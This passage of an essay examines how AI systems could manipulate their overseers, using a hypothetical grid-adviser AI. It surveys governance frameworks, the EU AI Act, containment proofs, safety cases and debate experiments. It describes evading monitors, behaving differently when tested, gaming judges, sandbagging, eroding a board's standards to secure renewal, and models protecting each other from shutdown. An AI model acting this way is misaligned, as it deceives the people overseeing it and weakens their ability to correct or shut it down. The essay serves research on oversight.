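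OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation as a risk again in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The company gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets no severity levels for manipulation, though it does for the other risks, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring could catch a propaganda campaign with thousands of accounts, but it is poorly suited to detecting an AI adviser that slants one report a year.

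OpenAI covers deception by the model itself under loss of control, which has three levels. At the middle level, a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At the top level, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. The levels depend on what the model can do, regardless of anyone's intent.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for persuasion. Of the company rules, its threshold for misaligned AI is the closest to the grid adviser's case. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could, "either deliberately or inadvertently", carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. One concern is that AI systems inside AI companies could manipulate the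 evidence used to assess their own safety.

For such systems, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that sabotage won't happen, which could include evidence that the models don't tend to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation itself but does not guarantee that it will. Its separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation.

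### The European rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques from being put on the market or used. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

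The ban covers AI systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", for example because they learned to game human feedback in training. Although the article uses the word "purposefully", it applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and under the European Commission's guidelines, the effect is enough. One example in the guidelines is an AI that behaves well while it is being evaluated and resumes its bad behaviour afterwards. The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

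The grid adviser's report of forty passed tests could therefore break the ban if it led the board to keep a dangerous system running. The article also counts harm to people other than the person deceived, such as the grid's customers. An authority would have to find out about the missing tests and show that serious harm was likely, but it would not have to prove that the adviser wanted renewal. The penalty would fall on the company that built or used the adviser, so it would deter the adviser only if the company could detect and correct its behaviour.

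The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models applies earlier, when companies assess a model's risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. The legal rules behind the code become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

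The code, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets can be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", which would include a board of five. "Enabling" suggests that a person is using the model, but the definition leaves open whether the strategy could be the model's own. Loss of control clearly includes deception by the model itself, which the code defines as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the model intends it.

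The code also requires companies to report serious incidents. If a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days of learning of the model's involvement. For the grid, the report would come after the blackout, since a misled board would not by itself be an incident of this kind.

### Which rules reach an AI acting on its own account

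| Rule | Whose intention it requires | Does it cover an AI acting on its own account? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | A person misusing the model | No |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and awareness of its situation | Nobody's | Yes, if it could undermine human control |
| OpenAI: harmful manipulation | Not stated, but the examples are campaigns run by people | Unclear |
| OpenAI: loss of control | Nobody's | Yes |
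| Anthropic: misaligned AI | Nobody's | Yes, if it could make a global catastrophe more likely |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Nobody's, because the effect is enough | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU code: harmful manipulation | Not stated, but "strategic" implies somebody's | Unclear |
| EU code: loss of control | Nobody's | Yes |

Rules that apply regardless of an AI's intentions avoid the difficult task of proving them. But most of these rules depend on companies testing their own models, so an AI that behaved differently when tested could stay below a threshold it should have crossed. Requiring companies to look for the problem doesn't give them a test that would catch an AI cleverer than its testers.

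These rules mostly do not cover an AI's ordinary tendency to favour one option over another. An AI adviser that favours gas is not evading anyone's control, and its recommendation may be defensible. The European Commission also exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. A country could therefore build gas plants instead of batteries because of an AI's bias without anyone breaking a rule.

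## Whether a superintelligence's influence could be controlled

Company frameworks and European law assume that developers can find out whether a system is safe and hold it back if it isn't. Some computer scientists think this will be impossible for a superintelligence, and one group has offered a mathematical proof.

### A proof that no program can check every other program

The proof comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. It builds on the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The new argument has four steps:

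1. Suppose there is a perfect checker, which can examine any program and its input and always answer correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program, and write a second one that runs the first in isolation and then, if the first one stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program does harm if the first one stops, and does none if the first one runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about the second program would therefore tell us whether the first one stops. The checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so it can't exist.

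The argument works for other kinds of harm too. If the second program sends the grid board a misleading report, the same steps show that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will mislead the board.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take in information as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that checking a superintelligence would be as hard as checking every possible program, so nobody could guarantee its containment.

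### Why one program may still be predictable

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, points out that some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still judge a particular program correctly. Developers could also use a cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs, so developers would have to design the adviser in a way that lets the checker prove it safe.

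The step from all programs to a superintelligence is also weak, because a system that can run any program doesn't have to act on the results. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, which can carry out any computation. The five board members have this ability too, so if it alone made a system impossible to trust, we couldn't trust them either.

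Alfonseca and colleagues answer the point about cautious checkers by arguing that formal verification, which proves that a program has a desired property, works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence that could help with epidemics or poverty would have to deal with far more of the world. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't depend on the halting problem, and better methods could overcome it. To verify a superintelligence's influence on beliefs, the developers would also need a precise definition of a misleading report and a model of how five people would read it.

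### Yampolskiy's argument

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, he writes, but nobody has shown that controlling a superintelligence is possible. He concentrates on the worst case, a system that keeps improving itself, because he thinks we will eventually have to face it. He thinks limits on what such a system can do would work only temporarily.

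Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that people dismiss the problem too quickly. Calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of, and a single working design would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is offering a proof, but he also writes that nobody currently knows with any confidence whether the problem is solvable. The lack of a proof that control is possible supports this more modest statement, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

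His point about partial safety depends on how the risk changes over time. A system with a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 10% chance of causing one within a century. But if people learned from experience and halved the risk every year, the total would never exceed 0.2%. Partial safety could then be enough, as long as the people in charge kept recognising what needed fixing.

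### When the overseers' standards change

Yampolskiy quotes Worley's definition of alignment, which requires that the AI learn people's values and that people know enough about the AI to believe it shares them. An AI adviser that is good at shaping beliefs could convince people that it shares their values when it doesn't, and it could also change those values.

Suppose that in the first year, the grid board would refuse to renew any adviser with an unexplained test failure. Over the next five years, the adviser argues that some failures are harmless, that investigating them wastes engineers' time and that other grids tolerate more of them. Each argument is reasonable. In the sixth year, the board renews the adviser despite three unexplained failures.

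The members may approve the adviser without being any more confident in it than before. If they used to require 90% confidence that it was safe and now require only 80%, an adviser they are 82% confident in wins a vote it would once have lost. The economists' limits on how far a rational listener's beliefs can move don't protect against this, because those limits apply only when the listener's threshold is fixed.

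*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes a similar case inside an AI company. An AI that helps with safety research earns the staff's trust, then presents each request for more access as a way to speed up that research. Its supporters believe they are making AI safer while they weaken the checks on it. It might also persuade them that its own welfare requires fewer restrictions. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that engineers can patch a technical weakness, but that if the values of the people responsible for safety change, this is much harder to reverse. Those people would first have to see the change as a problem. Linch similarly worries that AI persuasion could entrench preferences people would not have reached through better reflection.

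A board can have good reasons to change its standards. If it has learned which failures are harmless, it should worry less about them. To distinguish such a change from corruption by the adviser, we could ask whether the original members would have accepted the new standard after hearing both sides from someone else. That question becomes harder to answer once every expert the board might consult relies on the same adviser. The danger that long dependence corrupts a board's standards is so far mostly an inference, because persuasion experiments have not covered years of dependence.

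### Three ways to argue that a system is safe

Other researchers treat control as an engineering problem and ask what evidence would be enough. Dassanayake and colleagues propose that before a company uses a powerful model internally, it should make a safety case about manipulation. It could use any of three arguments:

| Argument | What the developer must show | What happens as ability grows |
|---|---|---|
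| Inability | The system could not manipulate its overseers even if it tried | Fails once the system is persuasive enough |
| Control | Safeguards would stop any attempt before it did serious harm | Fails once the system is better at manipulation than its testers |
| Trustworthiness | The system could succeed but would not try | Can survive, because it doesn't depend on the system's limits |

The inability argument requires a lot of testing. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest one possible standard: 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting it would take about 4,600 consecutive failures for each task, and realistic tests need human participants. The system would also have to be doing its best, since it might fail on purpose to appear harmless. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought developers could still use this argument for models at the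 time. AI has since beaten champion debaters in text conversations, so the argument is now harder to make, although changing a stranger's opinion is easier than getting an engineer to break security rules.

In the control argument, testers build a substitute for the real system, make it as manipulative as they can, and check whether the safeguards stop it. The result applies to the real system only if the substitute is at least as good at manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues expect that assumption to become hard to justify once systems are comparable to human experts, and a superintelligence would by definition surpass those experts. The people in the test must also be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible person the safeguards protect. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would strengthen the control argument, but they are becoming less reliable. Imperfect safeguards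 can still deter an adviser, as in the earlier example, where a one-third risk of discovery was enough. But a safety case must also cover an adviser that finds a way to avoid discovery.

The remaining argument is that the model is trustworthy, and Dassanayake and colleagues consider the current evidence for it insufficient. A model that behaves well in staged tests, or manipulates less as training goes on, may only be hiding how it would otherwise behave. Until research improves, they would use such evidence only to support the other two arguments. Those two would probably fail for a superintelligence, so its developer would have to rely on the argument with the least evidence.

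### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training trustworthy AI systems, and helping people judge their answers, by having two systems debate in a zero-sum game. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

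Suppose the grid adviser claims that a log of a million sensor readings contains exactly 212 faults, and a second AI disputes this. The board can't read a million entries, so it asks the adviser how many faults are in each half of the log. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and the second AI points out which. The adviser then splits that half and gives a figure for each part. After 20 rounds, the two AIs disagree about a single reading, which the board can check. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

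Irving and colleagues also describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can solve the problems in a class called P and check proposed answers to those in a larger class, NP. By judging a perfectly played debate, the same judge can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. They call this an analogy because the mathematical debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is an algorithm that follows its rules exactly.

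Real debaters may be unable to find a lie even when they know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can break an argument into many claims, only one of them false, so that neither side can work out which one it is. The paper proposes that the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that this design works only for questions whose answers don't depend on small changes in those estimates, and gives no answer to other questions.

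### What the debate experiments found

The grid board is now in what researchers call consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and a less capable judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges do worse in consultancy than in debate when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

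*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

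This is encouraging, but about half of the improvement would have occurred even if the debate had only confused people into guessing, since guessing is right 50% of the time. After the debate, people were still wrong 42% of the time. Combining several judges' answers by weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Weak AI judges matter because people don't have time to judge every debate in a model's training.

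A debater can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the right suspect. However, the researchers kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so that side could not expose the trick. They had also selected debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that human judges are vulnerable to these tricks, but it probably overstates how much a debater would gain from them against an alert opponent.

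Training is a harder test, because a model has many chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model trained without a critic, its scores from the judge rose while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model reached a slightly higher peak accuracy, 74.7% compared with 72.6%. But in early runs, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time. The method worked only after the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words.

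*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single criticism gave almost all of the benefit. This suggests that a second adviser would be of little use to the grid board unless its members did some checking themselves.

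None of these judges faced a superintelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the gap between human judges and superhuman debaters the core difficulty in designing such studies. To imitate this gap, researchers can hide information from the judge or use a weaker model as the judge, but these substitutes may not resemble the real gap.

A correct verdict doesn't rule out influence on other beliefs either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many honest ways to win and can choose among them for another purpose. The adviser could win a debate about gas plants with accurate arguments that also made outside auditors look incompetent. In their mathematical model, small biases in a debater's statements don't affect who wins, but the information these biases convey about a separate question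 can add up over the rounds. The model measures the information available to the judge, so it doesn't show how far a person's beliefs would move.

### When both debaters want the same thing

Debate relies on each AI system trying to expose the other. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that debate depends on the debaters being adversaries who don't pursue a shared goal. The scoring makes them rivals within the game, but they may also have goals for what happens after it.

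Suppose the second AI gets 1 point for winning and has an even chance of winning if it keeps quiet about a flaw in the grid adviser. If it exposes the flaw, it wins for certain, but the alarmed board switches both systems off and it loses *L* points. Exposing the flaw is worth 1 − *L* points and silence is worth 0.5, so it exposes the flaw only if *L* is less than 0.5. The two systems don't need to communicate or make a deal, because each can work out that silence benefits it.

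AI systems may have such a shared interest. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model without being given that goal. Some models deliberately introduced errors or disabled a shutdown process. It is therefore unsafe to assume that two AI systems will oppose each other in a debate just because the rules require it, though these results aren't evidence that they would collude. Using models from rival companies might help, unless both would lose if people trusted AI less.

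Buhl and colleagues, most of them at AISI, include this problem among the gaps in their own safety case. Debaters might avoid good counterarguments that they don't want humans to know about, and training can't reward an argument that neither side ever makes. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. Their safety case also limits only the share of wrong answers, so they restrict it to work in which a few errors do little harm. That would not cover the annual renewal vote, where a single dishonest answer could decide the outcome. Buhl and colleagues don't think debate can support a strong safety argument today, but they are hopeful that better techniques could change this.

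### The case for not building it yet

If nobody can show that a superintelligence would be safe, one option is not to build it. Yampolskiy holds that nobody should develop AI without such proof, according to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of his 2024 book. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* reports that he wants researchers, companies and governments around the world to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares also call for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Linch now leans towards giving a pause higher priority, after new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

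These proposals differ in how long they would last. A pause makes sense if control is possible but unsolved, because researchers could use the time to solve it. If Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, more research won't help, so the ban would have to be permanent.

A superintelligence's ability to influence beliefs is another reason to decide early how much to trust it. The grid board's standards are free of the adviser's influence only if the board sets them before hiring it, rather than after years of listening to it. Similarly, if people build a superintelligence before deciding how much to trust it, it may influence their decision. If they wait too long to build one, they can still change their minds.

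One objection to delaying superintelligence is that people would die in the meantime whom it might have saved by curing diseases or preventing wars. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the eventual system. A year's delay that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 9% is worthwhile if a disaster would be more than 100 times as bad as losing a year of benefits. But if careful developers stop and reckless ones carry on, the chance of disaster could rise to 11%, and the delay would then increase the risk as well as postpone the benefits. Advocates of an international halt accept this argument against stopping unilaterally, but they then have to explain how countries would verify that their rivals had stopped.

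A pause might also slow the research needed to end it. Kenton and colleagues had to train their critic to discover that it would exploit the judge. A pause could allow such experiments on weaker models, but researchers would still not know whether the results applied to a superintelligence. If resuming requires proof of complete safety, research may never provide it, since people can't offer such proof for most of the technology they already use.

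A ban would also need a way to recognise what it prohibits. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent. Supporters of a ban can reply that regulators don't need a perfect test and could set the limit well below dangerous levels of capability. But defenders of control give the same reply to the original proof, so anyone who uses it to defend a ban can't also treat the proof as decisive against control.
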